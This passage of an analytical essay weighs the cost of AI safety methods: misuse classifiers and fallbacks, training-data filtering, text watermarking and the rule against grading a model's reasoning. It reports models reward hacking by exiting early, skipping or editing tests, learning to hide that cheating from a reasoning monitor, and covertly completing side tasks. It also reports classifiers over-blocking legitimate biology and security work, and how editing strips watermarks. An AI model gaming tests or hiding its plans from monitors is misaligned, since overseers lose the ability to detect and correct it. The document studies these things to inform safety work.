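The second paper gives costs relative to the earlier system, so a reader has to convert them into a share of the guarded model's computing:

*3.5% × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%*

The conversion assumes that the earlier system in the second paper took the same share of inference as the system in the first. That can only be roughly true, because the classifiers and the models they guarded were different. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4 traffic is roughly 1%, which is close to the converted figure.

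The percentage a classifier adds to inference costs also depends on how expensive the guarded model is to run. A classifier that costs $1 per thousand answers adds 1% if the answers cost $100 to produce, but 5% if they cost $20. The same classifier can be a trivial expense for a developer's flagship model and a noticeable one for a cheap model. A hypothetical company that spends $5 billion a year on inference would save more than $1.1 billion a year if the added cost fell from 23.7% to 1%.

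### Adoption before the cost fell

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers in May 2025, about eight months before the redesign lowered their cost, so the lower cost does not explain why it adopted them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) attributes the decision to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments the company wrote for itself. The policy requires stronger protections once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out.

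Anthropic called the step a precaution and reserved the right to undo it, but it had little choice under its own policy, which requires the higher level of protection for any model that the company has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. No law required the classifiers, so this counts as voluntary adoption, but Anthropic had made the decision before anybody knew what the protections would cost.

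Anthropic was already using the costly generation of classifiers, but cost affected how much protection it adopted. The classifiers in its product were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false alarms, and the company warned that they might be easier to defeat. At first they covered only biological weapons. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate without giving a number, and it interpreted its policy as not requiring measures whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits.

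The policy also makes waiting the alternative to using classifiers, because the company has promised not to release a dangerous model without protection. In February 2025 Anthropic already hoped that classifiers would allow it to release models above its threshold, and 24% more computing is a small burden compared with months without a product. In Christiano's terms, the policy raised the tax that the company would accept, and later research lowered the tax itself.

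The same reasoning can lead to risk compensation. Anthropic had limited its first Mythos models to a small group of vetted partners because of the models' capabilities in biology and computer security. In June 2026 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with classifiers to block the most dangerous uses. The classifiers made each request less dangerous, and the company responded by giving far more people access to a more capable model. Whether the public is safer than under the old restriction depends on how often the classifiers fail to stop someone who means harm, which tests with bounties can only roughly estimate.

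### Blocked users and the fallback to another model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and the company preferred not to make everyone else wait. This avoided what Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax, but customers who wanted to use the model for biology mostly couldn't.

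When a classifier flags a customer's request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The customer sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and Opus 4.8 for computer security. This makes false alarms less annoying, so the company can set the classifiers to flag a wider range of requests.

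The classifiers still make models less useful to users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two testing companies' results with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to a substitute on about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. If the substitute scored ten points lower on those tasks, the overall score would drop by 0.8 points, which hardly anybody would notice. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and computer security, so the new model was hardly available to biologists.

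An average over all traffic doesn't show this concentration. If biologists send 0.5% of all requests and every false alarm falls on them, a system that wrongly blocks 0.05% of traffic blocks one in ten of their requests. The 2026 measurement covered a narrower set of classifiers on an earlier model, so the real rates for Fable 5 were much higher.

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports both the company's claims about drug discovery and the backlash over questions that were sent to an older model. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a complaint from a forum user whose software security research kept setting off the classifiers, although it didn't involve attacking anyone. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but Anthropic also tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on security work and does not recommend the model for professional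 biology. It charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those in biology, to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive.

The loudest objection at launch was to a restriction on requests about building frontier AI systems, not weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that a paragraph in the 319-page system card, the document describing the model's safety tests, revealed that Fable 5 would give worse answers to these requests without telling users. By September, Anthropic listed such requests among those that lead to a visible fallback. It was also running classifiers against distillation, in this case attempts to extract the model's reasoning. These classifiers protect the company's own product, so it has a strong incentive to keep them accurate and cheap.

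Complaints had some effect on the biology classifiers as well. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifiers' constitution to allow more harmless uses, retrained them and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented the next version of the model as a response to customers' feedback on safeguards, price and data retention.

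Greater accuracy can't remove the remaining conflict, because a vaccine researcher and someone developing a weapon may make the same request. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a user connected to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. A classifier flagged the request, and Claude refused it. The user then tried to reach less restricted models through a private network connection.

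Anthropic published five such cases but did not claim that the scientists were building weapons. The Greek news site Dnews reports in *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* that the virologist Kristian Andersen considers many of the experiments, perhaps all, basic biology. If he is right, the classifiers blocked legitimate research even while working as designed. But Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily and that no law requires anyone to do the same.

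Anthropic responds by checking who the customer is. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted customers get Mythos, so any business Anthropic loses because of the blocks is a commercial cost. Separate verification programmes for life scientists and security teams recover some of that business, and Anthropic extends them to a newer model in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The blocks have also spread to other products. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5, which does not have them.

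By 2026 the classifiers took little compute to run, but Anthropic still adjusted how much they blocked according to what a model could do, how customers reacted and how long the company was willing to delay a release.

### Other developers

OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a second check, which uses more compute, of the conversations that are. Filtering by topic is simple, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as students' biology homework, to the second stage. Anthropic's probe instead looks for signs of a harmful exchange from the start. OpenAI introduced its checks in 2025, when it decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology under its Preparedness Framework, a policy similar to Anthropic's.

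Other developers' practice varies more. In 2025 xAI described Grok 4's filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Google reported the same year that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning for such weapons under Google's safety framework, and that the company was taking precautions. Meta has published Llama Guard, a classifier that companies can run alongside its open-weight Llama models, but whoever downloads a model decides whether to use the classifier.

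These descriptions are not detailed enough for a ranking, and they don't show how well each filter works in late 2026. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's case better than the argument from cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each acted when a model approached a danger level the company had already set in writing, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so before the cheap design appeared. Publicity and the prospect of regulation may also have pushed them to act, so the written policies may not be the only reason.

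### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer releases a model's weights, or parameters, anyone can run the model without an external classifier. Refusal training is also a weak defence, because further training can remove it. The remaining option is to change what the model learns in the first place.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked the missing knowledge after the researchers tried to teach it to them with up to 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. But a model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Filtering an open model's training data therefore hinders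 attackers who lack good sources more than those who have them.

*Alignment Pretraining* instead uses pretraining data to make a model less inclined to deceive people or seek power. The researchers trained models of the same size and added artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents. Removing most existing text about AI reduced bad choices only from 45% to 31%.

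The effect persisted after the usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the treated model made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the untreated one. However, choosing between two written options is an easy test, and a model may behave differently when it carries out a long task.

The capability tax was two to four points on the average of seven tests, from a starting score of 49. Four points is about 8% of that score, which is larger than the paper suggests by calling the safety tax minimal. The researchers trained each model only once because of the expense (about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip), so some of the difference may be chance. They also found a less expensive method, which a developer could try on a model it already has: adding the documents in a short extra stage at the end, with about a tenth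 as much artificial text. This gave 15% bad choices after assistant training, compared with 13% for the full treatment.

OpenAI has used the first of these methods. It filtered weapons-related material out of the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight gpt-oss models. Cost was a small obstacle because it reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, comes mainly from Geodesic Research, a small research organisation, and its recommendation to developers is not evidence that any of them has followed it.

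A company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to prefer classifiers even when filtering the training data costs no more. It can switch off a classifier for a vaccine laboratory that has passed the company's checks. If it had removed the knowledge from the model instead, it would have to train another model to provide that knowledge to the laboratory.

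## Text watermarking, which leaves quality intact and can still cost customers

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but that a detector with a secret key can find. A teacher could use one to recognise an essay that ChatGPT wrote. A good watermark takes almost no computing, less than Anthropic's classifiers, and unlike them it doesn't block any customers' requests. If a low capability tax were enough to get a safety method adopted, developers should have adopted watermarks early. Google added one to its Gemini models in 2024. OpenAI had a working watermark by about 2023 but left ChatGPT's text unmarked until European law required a mark.

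### How a detector recognises marked text

When several words would do equally well, a language model picks one at random, and a watermark makes use of this freedom. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, afresh for each word. The model then becomes somewhat more likely to choose green words. If half the vocabulary is green, about half the words in ordinary text are green by chance. The detector counts the green words and calculates how far the count is from chance:

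*z = (green words − half of all words) ÷ (half the square root of all words)*

Suppose 140 of 200 words are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which ordinary text exceeds about three times in 100,000. A 50-word paragraph with the same share of green words has a z of only 2.8, so the detector misses it.

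A model that favours green words sometimes chooses a slightly worse word. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that avoids this on average. A simplified version has three steps.

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word at its usual odds. Both may be the same word.
2. The key and the previous four words give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
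3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance settles ties.

Suppose the model would continue "The road was" with "wet" 60% of the time and "damp" 40%. If only "wet" scores 1, it wins unless both draws are "damp", which raises its chance to 84%. If only "damp" scores 1, the chance of "wet" falls to 36%. If the scores are equal, which happens half the time, it stays at 60%. The average is 60%, the same as without the watermark. But the winning words have an average score of 0.62, compared with 0.5 in ordinary text, and a detector can measure the difference over a few hundred words. The real system usually runs 30 rounds for each word, which gives the detector more evidence from the same text.

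When the model is 99% sure of a word, the average score is only 0.505. Watermarks are therefore hard to detect in code, mathematics and statements of fact, where the model is often nearly sure of the next word.

Editing weakens the pattern because each word's score depends on the words before it. If the score depends on the previous four words, a word still counts as evidence only if all five are unchanged. Changing 10% of the words at random leaves about 59% of the evidence (0.9⁵), and changing 25% leaves about 24%. A paraphrase leaves few runs of five words intact. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais reports OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the watermark it released in 2026. In passages of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, replacing 10% of the words reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% reduced it to 17%.

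### The live test on Gemini

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. They watermarked some of the responses and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Standard benchmarks showed no loss of ability, and the watermark added negligible delay. Any capability tax was too small for these tests to detect.

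The result doesn't extend to every watermark. SynthID-Text has a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers quality, and even the setting in the live test makes repeated answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites studies of watermarks that made models less useful on later tasks or worse at following instructions.

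Some writers object to any influence on word choice. When Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in 2026, Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice any clarity or quality to hide clues in the text. No experiment can prove that a watermark meets that standard, since even 20 million responses can't rule out a tiny loss. But the watermark only affects the choice among words the model could already have produced, and on average it leaves their probabilities unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a loss that a reader would notice.

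Dathathri and colleagues say that demanding requirements for quality, detection and computing had kept developers from using watermarks in products. This supports the second premise of the argument for safety methods with a low capability tax, that the tax is the main obstacle to adoption. Google's conduct fits the premise, since its researchers met the requirements and Google put the watermark into Gemini before it had any legal duty to mark text.

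### The watermark OpenAI withheld

In August 2024, two months before that study appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported on a different obstacle at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), the company had debated a text watermark internally for about two years, and the watermark had been ready for about a year. A person familiar with the project told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

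OpenAI's own surveys explain some of the hesitation. In April 2023, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one, according to the newspaper's account, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if OpenAI introduced a watermark.

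According to the same article, internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective". That figure means little without the length of the texts and the false-alarm rate. In OpenAI's published results, textGrain detected about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two systems and tests may differ, but a teacher checking a short essay should not expect 99.9% accuracy.

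OpenAI gave two reasons publicly. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes OpenAI's statement that the method withstood local changes but was less robust when someone reworked the whole text. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write in English. The more accurate a watermark detector is, the more reliably it exposes those who used ChatGPT to correct their English. Detectors that judge style raise a different problem, because they may wrongly accuse such writers more often, whereas a watermark detector should not flag what they wrote unaided.

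Both concerns are reasonable, but neither involves a loss of model ability. Google's watermark is also vulnerable to rewriting, and Google used it anyway. Public promises didn't settle whether companies would use watermarks. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Google and OpenAI both made voluntary commitments to the White House in summer 2023 to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks.

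### Who benefits and who pays

Most of the benefit of a text watermark goes to teachers, editors and readers, few of whom pay OpenAI for it, while OpenAI bears the loss. If only one in ten of the users who said they would use ChatGPT less had left altogether, OpenAI would have lost about 3% of its users, even though the watermark carried no capability tax.

Technical research can do little about this loss of customers and may increase it, since a more accurate detector gives students who want to hand in ChatGPT's essays more reason to use a different chatbot. A detector that could distinguish text the model corrected from text it wrote would reassure people who only have their own writing corrected, but a watermark shows only that the model chose some of the words.

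If only one developer watermarks its text, it can lose users to rivals. DailyAI's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* points out that OpenAI's tool would recognise only ChatGPT's text, so users could move to another chatbot. If all the big chatbots mark their text, switching between them won't avoid the watermark. A shared rule can therefore prevent much of the loss, although people can still turn to open models that run on their own computers.

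Google accepted any commercial cost of watermarking. It may have expected a smaller cost than OpenAI did, because a watermark bothers users only if they think somebody will check for it. Google may also benefit more from recognising machine-written text because it owns a search engine. These explanations are guesses, but the companies evidently disagreed about whether watermarking was worthwhile, even though its capability tax was negligible for both.

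### Marking duties from August 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial in a machine-readable form. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated in the EU*, providers already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A fine of 3% of turnover is about as large as the loss of users in the example above, so it could plausibly reverse the decision.

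The EU's Code of Practice on marking is voluntary, but The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* stresses that the duty to mark binds companies whether or not they sign. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the code.

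California's transparency rules took effect in the same week, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. The rules require large providers to offer a free detection tool and to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text.

The table shows what three developers had adopted or announced by December 2026. Content Credentials are signed notes in a file's metadata that record where the file came from.

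| Developer | Images, audio and video | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Watermarks in images from 2023, later in audio and video | Watermark in Gemini from 2024 |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials in DALL·E 3 images by 2024; later SynthID watermarks in images and, from 31 July 2026, in audio | Watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, announced in October 2026; optional for customers of its programming interface |
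| Anthropic | Content Credentials in supported image files from August 2026 | Watermark worldwide in new models from August 2026, with older models added by December |

Google and OpenAI marked images before the EU duty applied. Some of the later marking may have been preparation for the Act, which the EU passed in 2024, but Google began marking images in 2023. The dates for Google's images and OpenAI's audio come from Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026).

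Only Google clearly adopted text watermarking before the law required it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the company's watermark as a response to the Act and describes the technology as early, with significant limitations. OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only in the EU, where it had to. Anthropic also adopted its watermark to comply. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to restrict it by region, so the wider adoption doesn't show that Anthropic wanted a text watermark for its own sake.

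### Detectors that few people can use

Because of the Act, far more text is now marked, but most of the people who would benefit from checking for the marks still can't. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible groups, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. It also warns that on six older models the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

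False alarms are one reason for caution. If a university checks 10,000 essays that students wrote without AI and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the detector wrongly flags about 100 of them. But the restriction delays much of the benefit. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the law but was disappointed that the public still had no effective detection tools.

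Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company marks its text. In September 2026 Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said it had marked, without access to the key. A published test that had found the watermark in an open model found nothing in Fable across ten set-ups, possibly because some watermarks leave a passage unmarked when its context has appeared before, and the test made the model copy its context from the prompt. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that was absent from two Claude models without a declared watermark. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was inconclusive under the plan he had fixed in advance. After Anthropic marked the other two models, one of them showed a similar pattern, which supports the view that the pattern comes from a watermark.

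According to Desmarais, the law also sets no clear benchmark for how good a watermark must be. This is the situation Shlegeris worries about, in which a developer looks for the least burdensome way to satisfy outsiders. A watermark that disappears after light editing might satisfy the rule and bother few customers while doing little to help teachers.

### How many customers left

Anthropic's watermarking announcement in August 2026 gave a first indication of how users respond to a real watermark. iFeng's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that dozens of people had posted on X that they were cancelling Claude. Business Insider interviewed four of them. One, who worked in public policy and paid for a plan that starts at $100 a month, was moving to Cursor and Grok. He worried that his own writing would carry a watermark even if Claude had only translated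 it or checked the spelling. Others feared that clients would ask questions about code.

Anthropic said it had seen no statistically significant increase in cancellations (Shah, 2026, *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions*). The company has an interest in saying so, and it made the statement within days of the announcement. Still, dozens of cancellations would be a trivial loss for a company that already had 300,000 business customers in 2025. The 30% in OpenAI's survey was probably a poor guide to what users would do, since people can say they would leave and then stay.

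The comparison is imperfect because Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's, and because it was widely known in 2026 that Claude's rivals would also have to mark text in Europe. Outside Europe, a customer who dislikes Claude's watermark can still switch to ChatGPT, which does not mark text by default. Few clients or employers could check for Claude's watermark in August, so more customers may leave if detectors become widely available.

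## The rule against grading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often write down what they are about to do, even when they are about to cheat. A coding agent that can't fix a program may write that the task is hard and that it could skip the tests instead. Developers who want to keep seeing such admissions reward the model for its actions and final answer during reinforcement learning, and never score its chain of thought. This rule changes nothing customers can see, so it shouldn't drive them away as a watermark might. That should make it one of the easiest safety methods to adopt voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted it, and in 2026 both disclosed that they had broken it by accident.

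Scoring a model's reasoning is risky because it rewards cheating without writing down the plan. Suppose an agent attempts 100 coding tasks. It solves 50 honestly and cheats on 20, and it writes down its plan to cheat in 19 of those 20. If the developer withholds the reward whenever a second model finds such a plan, those 19 attempts earn nothing, but the cheat with no written plan still earns the full reward. Training then makes that kind of cheating more likely, along with honest work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares unscored reasoning to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes.

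### What a monitor catches

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported how much it helps a monitor to read a model's reasoning. The researchers were training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model on coding tasks, rewarding it for passing tests. The model found two reward hacks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip a test. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model told to look for cheating.

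| What the monitor could see | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor missed 40% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions, but 5% when it could also read the reasoning. With the reasoning, 77% of the cases it flagged contained one of the two tricks, only slightly below the 81% with actions alone, and some of the other 23% were other kinds of cheating.

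The researchers could calculate these rates because a simple text search finds both tricks once somebody knows about them. The rates don't show how many unknown tricks the monitor missed, but the monitor flagged the skipped tests before the staff noticed them. It also caught rarer tricks. In one case, the model had found a compiled copy of the correct solution, left in the task by mistake, and turned it back into readable code.

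### What happens when the monitor sets the reward

Baker and colleagues then used a less advanced model to test what happens when a developer breaks the rule. The model could edit the tests it had to pass, although it was instructed not to. Rewarded only for passing, it learned to cheat by editing the tests, and its reasoning described the cheating. By halfway through training, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught nearly every case.

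In a second run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor found nothing suspicious. It solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The model's reasoning described sensible ideas for fixing the program, and then the model changed a test so that the program would pass.

A developer that follows the rule gives up the improvement in honest solutions. In principle, it could get that improvement and keep the model's plans visible by training against the monitor and stopping before the model learns to hide them. The researchers could tell when hiding began because they had planted a form of cheating that a program could detect. Ordinary training has no such check for every kind of cheating, so fewer alarms from the monitor could mean either less cheating or better hiding.

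Another option is to leave the monitor out of training and use it only on finished work. The researchers let the model try each task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. This gave fewer honest solutions than training against the monitor early in training, but it let through far less cheating later. The method can take 32 times as much computing, and midway through training the monitor often rejected every attempt.

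The experiment shows that a model can learn to hide its plans, but the cheating was very simple. A monitor that also saw the edited tests would have caught much of it, and a model may be unable to cheat in a complicated way without reasoning about it in writing. The experiment also doesn't show how much grading a much larger training run can include without harm, which became important when companies discovered their own mistakes.

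### A rule that mostly fits what developers already do

Baker and colleagues point out that training against a monitor of the reasoning is a form of process supervision, so the rule conflicts with it. They argue for relying partly on outcomes so that the model can reason freely. Baker had worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which recommended process supervision two years earlier. The rule and process supervision might be compatible if a developer graded only part of the reasoning, but nobody has shown that the rest would stay informative.

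Most developers were already using outcome rewards, so for them the rule's capability tax is close to zero in ordinary reasoning training. The tax appears where grading the reasoning would improve the model's performance, as in OpenAI's experiment, or would make its reasoning shorter and cheaper. OpenAI's researchers call this kind of sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

Customers like to see how a model reached its answer, but a company can't show them reasoning that contains, say, instructions for making a poison. Training the model to keep such content out of its reasoning would break the rule, but a separate model can write a summary for the customer that omits it. Summaries also make it harder for competitors to train their own models on the reasoning, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer them.

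Most of the immediate benefit goes to the developer too. When OpenAI's monitor found a trick, engineers could repair the faulty task and get a better model. The rule therefore has a low tax, draws few objections from customers and directly benefits the company that follows it. If those advantages were enough, developers would probably have followed it reliably.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error gave the code calculating rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached reward models, so it probably influenced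 some rewards.

This was at least the third time that Anthropic's training had exposed a model's reasoning to grading, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid grading Claude Opus 4's reasoning. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

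Anthropic does not know how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets. One of its tests measures whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. With long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The exposed reasoning may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable, and separating the two causes would require a version trained without the error.

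A more reassuring test replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its exact wording. But the test can't show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, which is the danger the rule addresses.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken one person a few hours. Inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have been enough. If 8% of episodes contain the error, a sample of 100 would miss it about once in 4,000 tries. The smaller Opus 4.6 error was much harder to find this way, because a sample of 100 would include it less than 1% of the time. An automatic test could cover far more episodes by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

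Redwood estimates that building a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks, a trivial development tax for a company of Anthropic's size. It speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

### OpenAI's search of its past training

When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training rewards. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when reasoning had been graded, ran it on past training and found that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, language models that graded answers had also been able to read the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For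 GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI investigated the damage in several ways:

- It compared the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no clear difference.
- It tracked monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour, from what it can see of the model. The models' scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.
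- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that graded reasoning on purpose, all but one of them with more affected samples than any of the released models. The reasoning did not change substantially in the respects it tested.

Redwood Research saw a draft and persuaded OpenAI to add missing information. It mostly agrees that the training probably did little harm. Its reviewer writes that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that a grader might penalise something too rare to affect an average.

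Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. They would make up 15 of every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the whole training run had ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, these attempts would still contain about 150 million tokens. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without a noticeable change in either the grader's average score or the monitorability score.

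The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the grading taught the models to suppress signs of such goals or of anything else concerning. If it did, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would have to plan them in writing, but people would lose an early sign that the model has goals it shouldn't. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with experiments on rare statements of this kind. The review also depends on trusting OpenAI, which kept some relevant facts private, including the scale of its reinforcement learning.

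### Whether reliance on readable reasoning makes developers careful

Redwood attributes Anthropic's mistakes to the company not relying much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. Keeping the reasoning informative was not a top priority, and Redwood thinks Anthropic takes more care with the central parts of its safety plan. Anthropic's own account partly supports this. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model describes its reasoning completely, and does not consider monitoring the reasoning a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. But in the same document, Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview can't do much complex, step-by-step thinking about a subject without writing about it. Training that taught the model to leave things out could weaken that argument, so the rule mattered more to Anthropic's case than Redwood's remark suggests.

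Redwood had heard that OpenAI put more effort into protecting the reasoning, and the known error in GPT-5.4 Thinking affected a smaller share of attempts than the one in Mythos Preview. This fits the idea that a developer follows the rule best when its safety plan depends on it. The evidence is thin, because it covers only two companies and the percentages are not fully comparable. It is unclear whether OpenAI's figure covers all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part. OpenAI also made the mistake even though its safety plan depended on the rule.

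Anthropic's later conduct offers a little more support. A news item from the trading platform Webull reports that Anthropic found the problem again in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to bring it below 0.1%. By then, readable reasoning was important to the company's safety argument. thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument starts from the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly, including at keeping things out of their reasoning, and that several other claims fail if this one is false. Anthropic's internal monitoring also uses the models' reasoning. This greater reliance on readable reasoning may explain the stricter controls, but so may embarrassment over the April disclosure.

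### What other developers report

OpenAI now publishes monitorability results in its system cards and has added them to older cards, back to o3. It has also released test data and code in the hope that other developers will report results for their own models. These tests measure how informative the reasoning is, but they can't confirm that a developer withheld the reasoning from its graders.

DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language breaks a strict version of the rule, although it doesn't penalise admissions of cheating and may make the reasoning easier for a monitor to follow. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI don't show how common accidental grading is at Google, xAI or other developers. Both companies found their errors in their own training systems, which outsiders can't inspect, so a developer that has disclosed no incidents may not have looked for any.

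### Mistakes that later models can inherit

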